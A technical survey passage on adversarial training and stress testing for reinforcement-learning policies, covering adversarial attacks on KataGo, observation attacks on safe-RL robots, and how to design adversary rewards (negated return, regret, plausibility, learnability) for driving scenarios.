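In tests on Hopper that applied one type of disturbance at a time, domain randomisation scored highest when the physics changed or commands arrived late, even though it had trained on changes of only 10% and the tests included a motor at 80% strength and pushes of 60 newtons. A version of Zhang and colleagues' observation-adversary training, with memory and the smoothness penalty, scored highest against false observations and also against altered commands, which it hadn't trained on. RARL did not score highest in any of these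 categories.

That result seems to count against RARL, but the policies were trained differently. The randomised policy used soft actor-critic, while the RARL policies used PPO and TRPO, which generally scored lower on the walking and running tasks. The observation-adversary policy trained for about 5 million steps, against 2 million for RARL. Together, the benchmarks are fair evidence that adversarial training beats ordinary training in bad conditions, but they give no good reason to prefer RARL to domain randomisation when the designer knows roughly which physical constants will vary.

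Combined disturbances are worse than any of them alone. Chen and colleagues combined changes in mass, friction and motor strength with pushes, noisy commands and a delay of one or two control steps. The strongest policies fell below half their undisturbed scores. On Hopper, a delay of 8 to 16 milliseconds by itself reduced the score by about two-thirds.

### Go programs and newly trained adversaries

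The most thorough test with new adversaries comes from the board game Go, in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, an open-source program, plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary that beat a 2022 version of KataGo in 97% of games. The adversary got KataGo to form a ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly treated as safe until the adversary captured it. The adversary was otherwise so weak that amateurs could beat it.

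Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against this "cyclic" attack. The first came from KataGo's developer, who from December 2022 started 0.08% of training games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions that showed the attack. For the second, Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary and the program in turn for nine rounds, with 18% of the program's games played against the latest adversary. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the original design caused the blind spot.

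They then froze each program and trained adversaries against it. These adversaries could query the program's network on any position but had no access to its weights. The program's strength depends on how much it searches before each move, measured in visits. About 64 visits are enough for superhuman play.

| Defended program | Adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
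| Attack positions, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Last adversary in the loop | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained cyclic | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The original adversary won no games against the first defence, but further training raised its win rate to 92%, using 8% of the computation that had gone into the defended program. The gift attack was a new kind of attack, in which the program needlessly gave up two stones and could not recapture because of the rules against repeating a position. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the newly found attacks to its training, but the May 2024 program still lost to another cyclic adversary.

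The nine-round defence shows why a test needs adversaries from outside the training loop. The final program lost only a few percent of its games to the earlier adversaries, so the defence would have looked successful if testing had stopped there. But an adversary that had never met the intermediate programs learned to beat the final one using less than 5% of the computation that had gone into training it. Some intermediate programs had also looked unusually strong because the adversaries trained against them did badly. The ninth adversary beat all of those programs, so Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck.

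The defences helped somewhat. The separately trained adversary almost stopped winning when the program searched more, and attacks on the defended programs were harder to find than the original. In the nine-round loop, attacking took 18 times as much computation as defending, so the method might work better if varied attacks could be found with less computation. But the program kept learning to recognise particular rings of stones, and small changes in shape that make no difference to a human defeated it again.

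This evidence needs care when applied to robots, because hazards such as wet floors aren't chosen to exploit a policy's weaknesses. A robot can therefore be useful without withstanding every adversary that someone could train. In Go, the program is required to win and the adversary is rewarded for making it lose, so the reward matches the requirement exactly. A badly chosen adversary reward therefore can't explain these failures, which occurred because training covered too few of the possible attacks.

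### Tests on physical machines

There is much less evidence from physical systems. The pendulum built by Gu and colleagues is a well-controlled example because the second motor stayed attached, without power, while they trained the standard policy. Both policies therefore trained with the same friction, and the difference between them came from the adversary's pushes. The task wasn't trivial, since the drive motor couldn't lift the rod directly and had to swing it at least three times to build up energy, but the system was still only a single rod with one joint.

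The other hardware results mentioned earlier support fairly narrow conclusions. Zhai and colleagues flew one quadcopter through two gates, and Naik and colleagues trained their walking robot with domain randomisation and no adversary.

Measurements from real machines can also make simulated tests more realistic. Chen and colleagues tested a policy that uses camera images to control a two-armed robot as it inserts a battery into a computer mouse. In the real robot's logs, they found a delay of 83 milliseconds and command errors of about 0.02 radians, so they set their simulated disturbances both below and above those values. The policy kept 95% of its performance under the largest change in gravity, but only 33% under the strongest image blur. A change in brightness altered the images seven times as much as the blur did but barely reduced performance, so the size of a disturbance poorly predicts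 its effect on the policy.

### Task scores and violated requirements

Most of these tests measure only the task reward, including those behind the rankings in *RRLS*, the attack results in *RoAd-RL*, the main comparison in *RobustRLlib* and Gu and colleagues' pendulum results. The pendulum's reward combines the rod's angle, its speed and the motor's effort in a single number, so a drop could come from a fall or from a slightly slower swing.

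A few tests count failures directly, as Naik and colleagues did with falls. Song (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Curricular Learning*, defines robustness as avoiding catastrophic states that can't be undone, such as collisions, and reports how often policies fail. Song's method, which breeds training scenarios of suitable difficulty, produced policies that were two to eight times less likely to fail than the alternatives. *Robust Gymnasium* includes tasks with a separate safety cost for excessive speed or falling. In one of its experiments, noise in the actions or in the reported cost quickly degraded one safety-trained algorithm but not another.

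*RobustRLlib* shows how far the two kinds of measure can diverge. In one task, a robot arm has to open a drawer by more than 30 centimetres without putting too much strain on the limits of its joints. Chen and colleagues tested two policies with friction, mass, damping and delay outside the training ranges. One was trained with domain randomisation, and the other with SPiDR, which adds a safety constraint to randomisation. Both opened the drawer in about 99.6% of runs. The SPiDR policy stayed within the joint-limit allowance in 84% of runs, and the randomised policy in none. This gap isn't surprising, because only SPiDR had trained with that allowance, but it doesn't show up in the success rates.

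The humanoid gave a similar result. The two policies with the highest returns stayed upright for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of runs with delayed commands. The returns were measured under a wider set of disturbances than the survival figures, so the choice of test may explain part of the mismatch.

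## What goes wrong when the adversary is paid for the protagonist's losses

Most adversaries described so far receive the negative of the protagonist's reward, so the designer does not have to specify a second reward function. This choice also determines what counts as a solution. Wu and colleagues note that the resulting zero-sum game has at least one Nash equilibrium if the numbers of states and actions are finite. The game may have several equilibria, but all give the protagonist the same expected return $V$, called the value of the game.

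A protagonist policy $\mu^*$ from any of these equilibria comes with a guarantee:

$$R(\mu^*, \nu) \ge V \quad \text{for every permitted adversary } \nu$$

The guarantee covers every disturbance within the budget, including wind or traffic that has no goal. But it is about the return, whereas people usually want to know whether the system will crash.

### The objection

The argument against the negated reward has two premises and a conclusion.

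1. The adversary looks for situations in which the protagonist's return is as low as possible.
2. The task reward is a proxy for the system requirement, and also scores things the requirement doesn't mention, such as speed or comfort.
3. The situations with the lowest return therefore need not be the ones that violate the requirement.

*RAT* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that collects coins near a bomb. An attacker that minimises the robot's return steers it away from the coins but not into the bomb.

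The first premise is true by definition, at least for a well-trained adversary, so the argument depends on the second. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) gives good evidence for it. Of the 19 papers it reviewed that trained self-driving cars by reinforcement learning, 13 used reward shaping, meaning extra reward for behaviour that tends to help, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. Designers add these terms to speed up learning, but they can discourage good driving. For instance, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Under the negated reward, an adversary would be rewarded whenever it made the car change lanes, even when that was the right thing to do.

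### A reward that makes lagging cost more than crashing

Wang, Nair and Althoff (2020), in *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained an adaptive cruise control, which follows the car in front at a safe distance. The requirement was never to hit that car and never to drive backwards. One of their adversaries drove the leading car and received the negated reward. With $d$ for the gap between the cars, $d_{\text{safe}}$ for the safe distance, and $v$ and $v_{\text{lead}}$ for the two speeds, the task reward at each step was

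$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{after a collision or driving backwards} \\ -0.1\, e^{-5 d / d_{\text{safe}}} & \text{if } d < d_{\text{safe}} \\ -0.05\, e^{-5 v / v_{\text{lead}}} & \text{if } v < v_{\text{lead}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The third line penalises the car for falling behind, but only when the gap is safe. A run lasts up to 500 steps, or 20 seconds, but a collision ends it immediately.

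Suppose the car drives at half the leader's speed. It receives a penalty of $0.05\, e^{-2.5}$, or about 0.0041, at each step, which adds up to about 2.05 over 500 steps. A crash brings a penalty of 1 and stops any further penalties. Without discounting, the adversary therefore earns about twice as much by driving away from a lagging car for all 500 steps as by causing a crash at the start. The adversary earns more from lagging than from the crash after 244 steps, or just under ten seconds.

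| What happens | Adversary's total |
|---|---|
| Crash on the first step | 1 |
| Car drives at half the leader's speed for 500 steps | 2.05 |
| Car follows at half the safe distance for 500 steps | 4.10 |
| Car stands still for 500 steps while the leader moves | 25 |

A crash on the last step would add 1 to any of these totals, but a car that has been lagging for 20 seconds is too far behind to hit anything. Following too closely is a more useful failure for the adversary to find, because practice at short distances should help the car avoid crashes.

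Discounting weakens the effect. With the common discount factor of 0.99, 500 steps at half speed are worth only 0.41, so an immediate crash earns more. Lagging still earns more than an immediate crash if the car drops below about a third of the leader's speed. Half-speed lagging also earns more than a crash that takes over 90 steps, about 3.6 seconds, to cause.

These totals show the adversary's incentives, which may differ from what it manages to do. A competent car speeds up when the leader pulls away, and the penalty disappears. Wang and colleagues do cite this kind of mismatch to explain why the negated reward led to more crashes than their own method, which searches for violations of a formal requirement. They say the learned adversary looks for situations where the protagonist's reward is low, which aren't necessarily dangerous.

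Their second experiment suggests that this can't be the whole explanation. It used a braking assistant whose reward was −1 for a collision or driving backwards and 0 otherwise, so the reward matched the requirement. The negated-reward adversary still produced a less safe policy than their method did. One possible reason is that an adversary can learn very little from a reward that stays at zero until a crash.

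The problem with runs that end early also affects adversaries that maximise a safety cost directly. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) points out that the total cost of a run is the violation rate per step multiplied by the number of steps. An attack that ends the run early can therefore be more damaging but have a lower total cost, so the paper also reports violations per step and how often runs end early.

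### Attackers that raise the reward

Lowering the reward can even make a system safer. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, studied policies that should maximize task reward while keeping a separate expected safety cost below a limit $\kappa$.

In their "Run" tasks, a simulated robot earns reward for covering distance and incurs a cost for each step on which it breaks a speed limit or crosses a boundary. In their "Circle" tasks, it earns reward for running around a large circle but must stay in a zone narrower than the circle. They trained policies with PPO-Lagrangian, an algorithm that adjusts the weight on the safety cost during training, and then attacked the finished policies by slightly falsifying their observations. At each step, one version of the attacker used a critic to find the false observation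 that would lead to the action with the highest expected reward. Another version did the same for the highest expected cost, and a third minimised the reward.

The table shows average return, then average safety cost, over five training seeds with 50 runs each. The cost limit in training was 5.

| Task | No attack | Reward-lowering | Reward-raising | Cost-raising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 / 0.2 | 497 / 0.0 | 625 / 184 | 625 / 184 |
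| Drone-Run | 346 / 0.0 | 265 / 0.0 | 359 / 79 | 340 / 79 |
| Ant-Run | 703 / 1.3 | 498 / 0.0 | 714 / 121 | 693 / 66 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 / 4.5 | 68 / 1.2 | 232 / 81 | 186 / 67 |

The reward-lowering attacker reduced the return on all four tasks but caused almost no violations. Random noise of the same size caused more violations on every task, with a cost of 16.7 on Car-Run and 20.5 on Drone-Run. The reward-raising attacker caused violations on most of Car-Run's 200 steps, and on Ant-Run it caused nearly twice as many as the attacker that directly aimed to cause them.

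In the Run tasks, an adversary can easily reduce the robot's reward by slowing it down, but this also keeps the robot under the speed limit. Raising the reward means making the robot go faster, which can push it over the limit.

Liu and colleagues also argue more generally that if an attacker raises the return of the best safe policy at all, it must have made the policy exceed the cost limit. The best safe policy has, by definition, the highest return of all policies that respect the limit, so any behaviour with a higher return, which they call "tempting", must exceed it.

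This argument applies only when tempting behaviour exists and the attacker can bring it about. On Drone-Circle, the attacker that tried to raise the reward instead cut the return from 707 to 122, and the cost rose only to 20. One likely reason is that its critic valued each action as if the policy would act normally afterwards, but the attack continued. On Car-Circle, the return also fell, from 447 to 296, but the cost reached 89, so temptation can't explain those violations.

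Which attacker is stronger also depends on the learning algorithm. Against policies trained with a version of soft actor-critic on Car-Circle, the cost-raising attacker caused more violations than the other attacker at every setting tested, for example 113 compared with 44.

Training against either attacker made the policies much safer. On Ant-Run, the cost under the reward-raising attack fell from 121 to 1.6 for policies trained against that attack and to 5.3 for those trained against the cost-raising one. Their returns without an attack fell from 703 to 596 and 615 respectively. On Car-Circle, they lost about 40% of their return without an attack. Liu and colleagues showed that the reward-lowering attacker is bad at finding violations, but they did not train any policies against it, so their results only suggest that such training would produce unsafe policies.

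### The case for the negated reward

Defenders of the negated reward can reply that these examples show faults in the task reward. If the task reward fully encoded the requirement, its negative would be the right goal for the adversary.

The cruise-control example supports this reply. The protagonist trains on the same numbers, so without discounting it would also score higher by crashing at once than by spending 20 seconds at half the leader's speed. Almost everyone would consider the crash worse. Knox and colleagues recommend checking rewards for this kind of disagreement, and most of the rewards they tested failed. If the crash penalty were above 50, no run without a crash could score lower than a run with one, because the other penalties never exceed 0.1 per step.

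Even the published reward could guarantee safety if training found a good enough equilibrium. No step earns positive reward and a crash reduces the reward by 1, so without discounting the expected return is at most minus the probability of a crash. A policy whose expected return is at least −0.01 against every permitted adversary would therefore crash in at most 1% of runs. But if the guaranteed return is only −2, because the adversary can make the car lag, the bound doesn't limit how often the car crashes.

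Liu and colleagues' comparison is also less damaging than it looks. Their reward-lowering attacker's objective omits the safety cost, but PPO-Lagrangian trains the protagonist on roughly $r - \lambda c$, where $c$ is the cost and $\lambda$ is its adjustable weight. Negating this objective gives $\lambda c - r$, which rewards violations. On Car-Run, the reward-lowering attack reduced the return by 64, while the reward-raising attack increased it by 64 and added 184 to the cost. An adversary trained to maximize $\lambda c - r$ would score higher with the second attack whenever $184\lambda - 64 > 64$, or $\lambda$ is above about 0.7.

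The best experimental evidence for the negated reward comes from *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*. The paper argues that the misaligned adversaries are those that aim only for collisions, because they miss other failures, such as a car leaving the road or stalling at a junction, and the driving policy can overfit to a few kinds of crash. The paper's adversary instead minimises the car's whole return, which includes heavy penalties for collisions.

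The most relevant comparison is with CAT, an earlier method whose adversary targets collisions. Averaged over six learning algorithms and five sets of test traffic, policies trained with the negated return crashed in 25.8% of runs and those trained with CAT in 27.9%. The difference is smaller than the typical variation between seeds, about 3 percentage points, but the policies trained with the negated return crashed less often on all five sets, including CAT's own attacks. Letting the negated-return adversary keep learning reduced the crash rate to 24.0%. So targeting collisions doesn't necessarily prevent more of them, at least when the task reward already penalises them heavily.

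Whether lagging is a distraction also depends on what the car is required to do. If it must keep up with traffic as well as avoid crashes, an adversary that makes it lag has found a real failure.

This defence depends on a reward that fully encodes the requirement, which is very hard to write. The reward must rank outcomes correctly and also give the right trade-offs between risks. Suppose people would accept 20 seconds of lagging to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of a crash. If the penalty for that lagging is 2.05, the crash penalty would have to be about two million. Penalties that far apart would make learning difficult.

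A reward that encodes only the requirement has the opposite problem. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a reward which penalises only collisions gives a near-collision the same score as safe driving. Such a reward also gives a parked car a perfect score. Wang and colleagues chose the coefficients of their cruise-control reward by grid search, and report that the graded penalties for distance and speed, the same terms that caused the mismatch, improved the car's performance significantly.

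Some shaping terms avoid this problem. If the designer gives each state a score $\Phi(s)$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward at each step, the discounted sum of these additions over a run is $-\Phi(s_0)$, provided the score is zero where runs end. Neither player can affect the starting state, so the extra reward guides learning without changing the adversary's incentives. This works for hints about how to achieve a goal, such as staying near the centre of the lane, but it can't remove a conflict between two real goals, such as safety and speed.

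### What a separate reward gives up

The alternative is to give the adversary its own reward, such as 1 for each crash. This makes the game general-sum, so one player's gain need not equal the other's loss. An invented game with round numbers from the cruise-control example shows what changes. Its entries are the car's returns.

| | Leader brakes hard | Leader drives off |
|---|---|---|
| Car follows closely | −1 (crash) | 0 |
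| Car hangs back | 0 | −2 |

Under the negated reward, the minimax policy follows closely two-thirds of the time. Its expected return is −0.67 whatever the leader does, but the car crashes in two-thirds of runs if the leader brakes. Raising the crash penalty from 1 to 100 reduces that crash rate to about 2%.

If the adversary instead earns 1 for a crash and nothing otherwise, the car always hangs back in every equilibrium, so it never crashes. But its return now differs between equilibria. Once the car hangs back, the adversary earns nothing whatever it does, so it might brake every time, which gives the car 0, or only two-thirds of the time, which gives the car −0.67. If a real leader always drives off, the car gets −2, which is worse than in any equilibrium. The separate reward therefore produces a policy that meets the requirement but loses the guarantee on the return.

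The convergence proofs covered earlier also assume zero-sum games, so they don't apply to general-sum ones. This may matter little in practice, since the proofs don't cover the neural networks used in most experiments. Adversarial training doesn't require a zero-sum game, and *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) presents algorithms for the general-sum case.

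The larger problem is that someone has to design the second reward. In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, for example, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) had to choose four weights in the reward for an adversary trained to make a robot fall. Wang and colleagues note that a general-sum game requires a sophisticated hand-made reward, which is hard to get right, but that a zero-sum game requires finding a Nash equilibrium, which is hard in large continuous problems.

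Using regret as the adversary's reward partly solves this problem. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced PAIRED, in which the adversary designs environments and a second agent, the antagonist, acts in the same environments as the protagonist. The adversary's reward is the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's. The game is still zero-sum, because the adversary maximises this difference and the protagonist minimises it. As *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) explains, an adversary rewarded with the negative of the protagonist's return has a reason to make tasks impossible, but the PAIRED adversary does not.

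Rewarding the adversary for regret removes its incentive to set impossible tasks, but regret is calculated from the same task reward, so it keeps that reward's errors. In the cruise-control example, if the leader is too fast for any car to follow, the best possible return is also −2.05, so the regret is zero and the adversary gets more reward for causing an avoidable crash. But if a better policy could have kept up, the regret from lagging is the full 2.05, still twice the regret from the crash.

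Regret is also hard to use in practice. The best possible return is usually unknown, and if the antagonist stops improving, the adversary can no longer help train the protagonist. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) adds that many policies can share the lowest possible worst-case regret but perform very differently in ordinary conditions, and the objective doesn't distinguish between them.

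## Hand-built adversary rewards

A designer can write a separate reward for the adversary instead of negating the policy's reward. The designer starts by rewarding the failure of interest, then adds terms until the adversary stops finding useless examples of it. For example, suppose a car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 11 metres per second (about 40 kilometres an hour) while a pedestrian stands at the kerb, and the adversary chooses the pedestrian's acceleration at every step. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) studied a version of this scene in which the car's sensors are also noisy.

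Several of the rewards below come from research on testing finished systems. They are relevant to training because RARL also keeps the protagonist's policy fixed while the adversary learns. If a reward helps an adversary find useful failures in a car whose policy is fixed, it is a reasonable candidate for the adversary's half of the training loop.

### Paying for collisions

The simplest reward is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The adversary can earn it by making the pedestrian leap at the car, causing a collision that no driver can prevent. *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, 2019) gave this kind of reward to an adversary that drove another car in a simulator. The car under test failed in 98% of runs, and so did the adversary's car, because it deliberately drove into the car under test.

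A collision bonus stays at zero until the first collision, so designers often subtract the distance by which the pedestrian missed the car from the reward. A miss of 2 metres then scores better than one of 20. This speeds up the search but doesn't discourage leaping in front of the car. A tight disturbance budget would rule out superhuman leaps, but it would still let the pedestrian run into the car at an ordinary human speed.

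### Plausibility

Adaptive stress testing adds a term for how likely the pedestrian's behaviour is. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns aircraft of impending collisions. They point out that in many settings a failure is almost always reachable, since an oncoming car can always swerve into one's lane at the last moment. The useful question is which failures are most likely. Answering it requires a model $p(x \mid s)$ of how probable each disturbance $x$ is in state $s$, which engineers can build from expert knowledge or from data. The adversary's reward is

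$$R(s, x) = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

where $d$ is the miss distance and $R_E$ is a bonus of zero or more. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), the bonus is generally zero. Adding up logarithms is the same as taking the logarithm of a product, so among runs that end in failure, the one with the highest total is the one with the highest probability.

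Suppose a pedestrian walks normally with probability 0.9, hesitates with probability 0.09, and lunges with probability 0.01 at each step. The table compares three invented runs of ten steps.

| Pedestrian's behaviour | Outcome | Probability | Sum of logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten normal steps | Car passes 2 metres away | 0.35 | −1.05 |
| Nine normal steps, one hesitation | Collision | 0.035 | −3.36 |
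| Seven normal steps, three lunges | Collision | 0.0000005 | −14.55 |

The hesitation now scores much higher than the lunges. But if $R_E$ is zero and $d$ is in metres, the harmless run scores −1.05 − 2 = −3.05, which is higher than either collision. Lee and colleagues note that the gap between $R_E$ and $-d$ has to be large enough for the adversary to prioritize failures. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) ensured this at the crossing by penalizing any run without a collision by 10,000 plus 1,000 times the miss distance.

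Their plausibility term also differs from the original. It uses the unsquared Mahalanobis distance, which for a single number is how many standard deviations an action lies from the expected one. For a normal distribution, the log-probability falls by half the square of that distance. One action four standard deviations away therefore lowers it by 8, while four actions each one standard deviation away lower it by 2 in total, which makes the four small deviations about 400 times as likely. Without the square, both receive a penalty of 4, so the adversary has no reason to avoid the large deviation.

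The likelihood of a failure doesn't measure its severity. Once Lee and colleagues' search finds a failure, it optimizes only for making that failure more probable, so a slow bump can outrank a slightly rarer fatal crash. The flight-management paper added severity to the reward. Likelihood also doesn't show who was at fault in a collision.

### Blame and variety

When Corso and colleagues ran the standard method at the crossing, it tended to find collisions the car couldn't have avoided, and to find the same kind repeatedly. They tried a separate remedy for each problem.

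The experiment assigned blame using part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that would prevent all collisions if everyone followed them. The rules use the speeds and braking power involved to calculate a safe distance ahead and to the side. With the experiment's settings, a car travelling at 11.1 metres per second needs 9 metres to stop. If the pedestrian is already in its path when the gap closes to 9 metres, the car has to brake hard. If the pedestrian steps into its path when the car is already closer than that, the car only has to avoid moving sideways towards them.

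The new reward counts a collision as a failure only if the car broke these rules on more than a chosen fraction of the steps. For runs that don't qualify, that fraction also replaces the miss distance as guidance. (The published formula subtracts it, which would steer the adversary towards runs in which the car drives well. The accompanying explanation implies the opposite sign.)

Corso and colleagues trained an adversary with each reward and drew 1,000 sequences of disturbances from each adversary. Under the original reward, the car was blameless in the most common type of collision. In one example, the pedestrian walked into the side of the car while it was already slowing down. Under the new reward, the car had broken the rules in every collision, usually for more than a quarter of the run. In one of these, sensor noise made the car drive straight into a pedestrian who had walked out in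 front of it, a fault that engineers can fix.

The reward increases when rules are broken, so it isn't surprising that using it uncovered more rule-breaking. It also has the same gaps as the rules. For example, a careful driver slows down when a child is playing near the kerb, but the rules used here require nothing until the distances become unsafe.

To get more varied failures, one study added a bonus to the adversary's reward for collisions whose paths lie far from those already found. The study tested this in a scene with two cars and two pedestrians, where coming within half a metre counted as a failure. Each search returned 25 failures.

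| Type of failure | Original reward | With variety bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian gets too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| Car gets too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car gets too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

With the original reward, every failure involved a pedestrian approaching a car that had stopped well before the crossing. With the bonus, ten of the 25 failures pointed to possible faults in the cars. The pedestrian still caused the other 15, partly because the bonus measures differences between paths, not causes. For example, it counts running into a stopped car from the left and from the right as different failures. Combining the bonus with the blame rule might remove these cases, but Corso and colleagues left that to future work.

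### Giving the pedestrian a goal

Another way to discourage leaping is to give the adversary something to lose. Wachi gave each adversary a personal reward for pursuing its own goal, and added the reward for making the tested car fail:

$$r = r_{\text{personal}} + \alpha\, r_{\text{adversarial}}$$

In the driving experiment, the adversary's personal reward depended on following its lane and keeping up its speed, so crashing reduced that reward. The tested car followed fixed rules and failed if it had an accident or arrived very late. The table shows failure rates over 1,000 runs with one adversary.

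| Adversary's reward | Tested car fails | Adversary fails |
|---|---|---|
| Personal only | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| Adversarial only | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Both | 5.4% | 1.9% |
| Both, with the failure bonus spread over the run | 42.3% | 1.8% |
| Full method | 78.1% | 2.8% |

The personal reward kept the adversary from crashing, but simply adding the two rewards produced almost no failures. Most of the improvement came from techniques that made the rare failures easier to learn from. One spreads the bonus over the run, giving more to steps when the two cars were close. Another ensures that training uses enough runs in which the tested car failed. A third identifies which adversary caused the failure. It raised the failure rate from 42.3% to 65.6% even though there was only one adversary, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

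The successful attacks were more interesting than deliberate crashes. In one, the tested car hit a rock while the adversary touched nothing. At the crossing, however, a personal reward discourages the accident that the designer most wants to prevent. Suppose the adversary plays the pedestrian and gets 1 for crossing safely, −5 for being hit, and a bonus of $\alpha$ if the car has any accident. An uneventful crossing earns 1, being hit earns $\alpha - 5$, and making the car swerve into a barrier earns $\alpha + 1$. The adversary will always choose the barrier if it can, and it prefers being hit to an uneventful crossing only if $\alpha$ is more than 6. Real pedestrians also want to cross safely, but they get hit because they misjudge a gap or don't look, and a well-trained adversary has no reason to do either.

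### Unsolvable crossings and regret

A pedestrian can behave naturally and still make a collision unavoidable, for instance by stepping off the kerb 4 metres in front of the car. Training on such a scene is mostly wasted, because every action leads to the same collision. An adversary that minimises the car's return will still search for these scenes.

Rewarding the adversary for regret removes that incentive. In the next example, the car receives −100 for a collision and up to 10 for a safe passage, less a small penalty for delay. At 15 metres, the current car brakes in time in half its runs and scores 8 in those runs, so its average return is (8 − 100)/2 = −46.

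| Distance when pedestrian steps out | Best return | Car's return | Negated reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 metres | 10 | 9 | −9 | 1 |
| 15 metres | 8 | −46 | 46 | 54 |
| 4 metres | −100 | −100 | 100 | 0 |

An adversary with the negated reward chooses 4 metres, while one rewarded for regret chooses 15 metres. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that regret is low in trivial and impossible environments and highest in hard but solvable ones.

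The zero in the last row depends on every collision having the same penalty. If the penalty rose with the speed of impact, the best driver might get −60 at 4 metres by braking immediately, while the current car still got −100. The regret would then be 40, and the car could learn from the scene to reduce the harm of a crash it can't avoid.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, the PAIRED paper, also proves that any policy with the lowest worst-case regret succeeds in every environment where success is possible. The proof assumes that at least one policy can do this, that every outcome is either a success or a failure, and that the gap in return between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread within either group. Choosing the policy with the highest worst-case return gives no such guarantee. In the paper's example, a policy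 that always fails with a return of 0 has a higher worst-case return than one that earns 100 in one environment and −1 in another that no policy can solve.

In the experiments, adversaries placed walls in a grid that an agent had to cross. The trained agents were then tested on human-designed mazes. PAIRED's agents solved one maze in 40% of trials and another in 18%. Agents trained against the negated reward solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained with domain randomisation solved neither. On a simulated hopping robot, the negated-reward adversary drove the return to zero once it could apply forces as strong as the robot's own, whereas PAIRED's adversary kept the task possible.

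Lee and colleagues had a similar idea for stress testing. Their differential stress testing runs two systems side by side and searches for likely failures of one that the other avoids. They used it to compare ACAS X with the older system it was to replace. In driving, a collision was avoidable if another driver avoids it under the same conditions. But neither this method nor PAIRED will find a weakness that both drivers share.

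### Estimating regret

The best achievable return is rarely available for driving scenes, as *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes, so methods have to estimate regret. PAIRED subtracts the protagonist's average return from the second agent's best return. Many later methods drop the second agent and estimate regret from the protagonist's own record. One common score subtracts the return predicted by the protagonist's value network from the highest return the protagonist has achieved in that environment. Another measures how often, and by how much, outcomes exceed the network's predictions.

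In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested these two scores on a simulated robot that navigates around obstacles using a laser range finder. They collected 2,500 environments, with the robot's success rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Neither score reliably picked out the environments that the robot solved only sometimes. The first rose slightly with the success rate, and the second was so noisy that it often favoured environments the robot had already mastered. This is probably because the robot sees little of its surroundings, which makes its value predictions poor.

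They instead chose environments by a simpler score, learnability, which they took from 2023 work by Tzannetos and colleagues. If the protagonist succeeds with probability $p$, the score is

$$p(1 - p)$$

The learnability score is 0.25 when the car passes a crossing half the time, and zero when it always or never does. Training on environments with high learnability gave better agents than the older scores did. In three of the four test domains, agents were tested on the solvable environments where each did worst. In the fourth, where several robots share the space, they were tested on hand-designed and randomly sampled maps. True regret also worked well when Rutherford and colleagues removed the unsolvable environments in advance. When they kept those environments, the failure rate they used as a stand-in for regret was highest in the impossible ones, and training went badly. *Dreaming in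 Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) has since adopted the learnability score.

Learnability is less suited to safety than these results suggest. A crossing where the car hits the pedestrian in 1% of runs scores 0.0099, about a twenty-fifth of the score for a crossing where it hits them in half. A 1% collision rate is still terrible for a car, but the adversary would mostly pass over such crossings. Estimating $p$ also takes many runs per environment, and the score applies only to tasks that end in either success or failure.

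Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, went back to estimating regret. Their method takes the highest return the value network predicts during a run and subtracts the return that actually followed. If the highest prediction is 8, when the car is 30 metres from the pedestrian, and the run ends in a collision at −100, the estimated regret is 108. The car doesn't need to have already succeeded in an environment, so the method can identify harder environments than the older scores can. In their experiments, it consistently did better than those scores.

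However, an over-optimistic value network also gives high scores to impossible environments. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero for any environment that the protagonist has never solved. That removes the pedestrian at 4 metres, but it also removes any solvable crossing that the car hasn't solved yet.

### Regret that no training can remove

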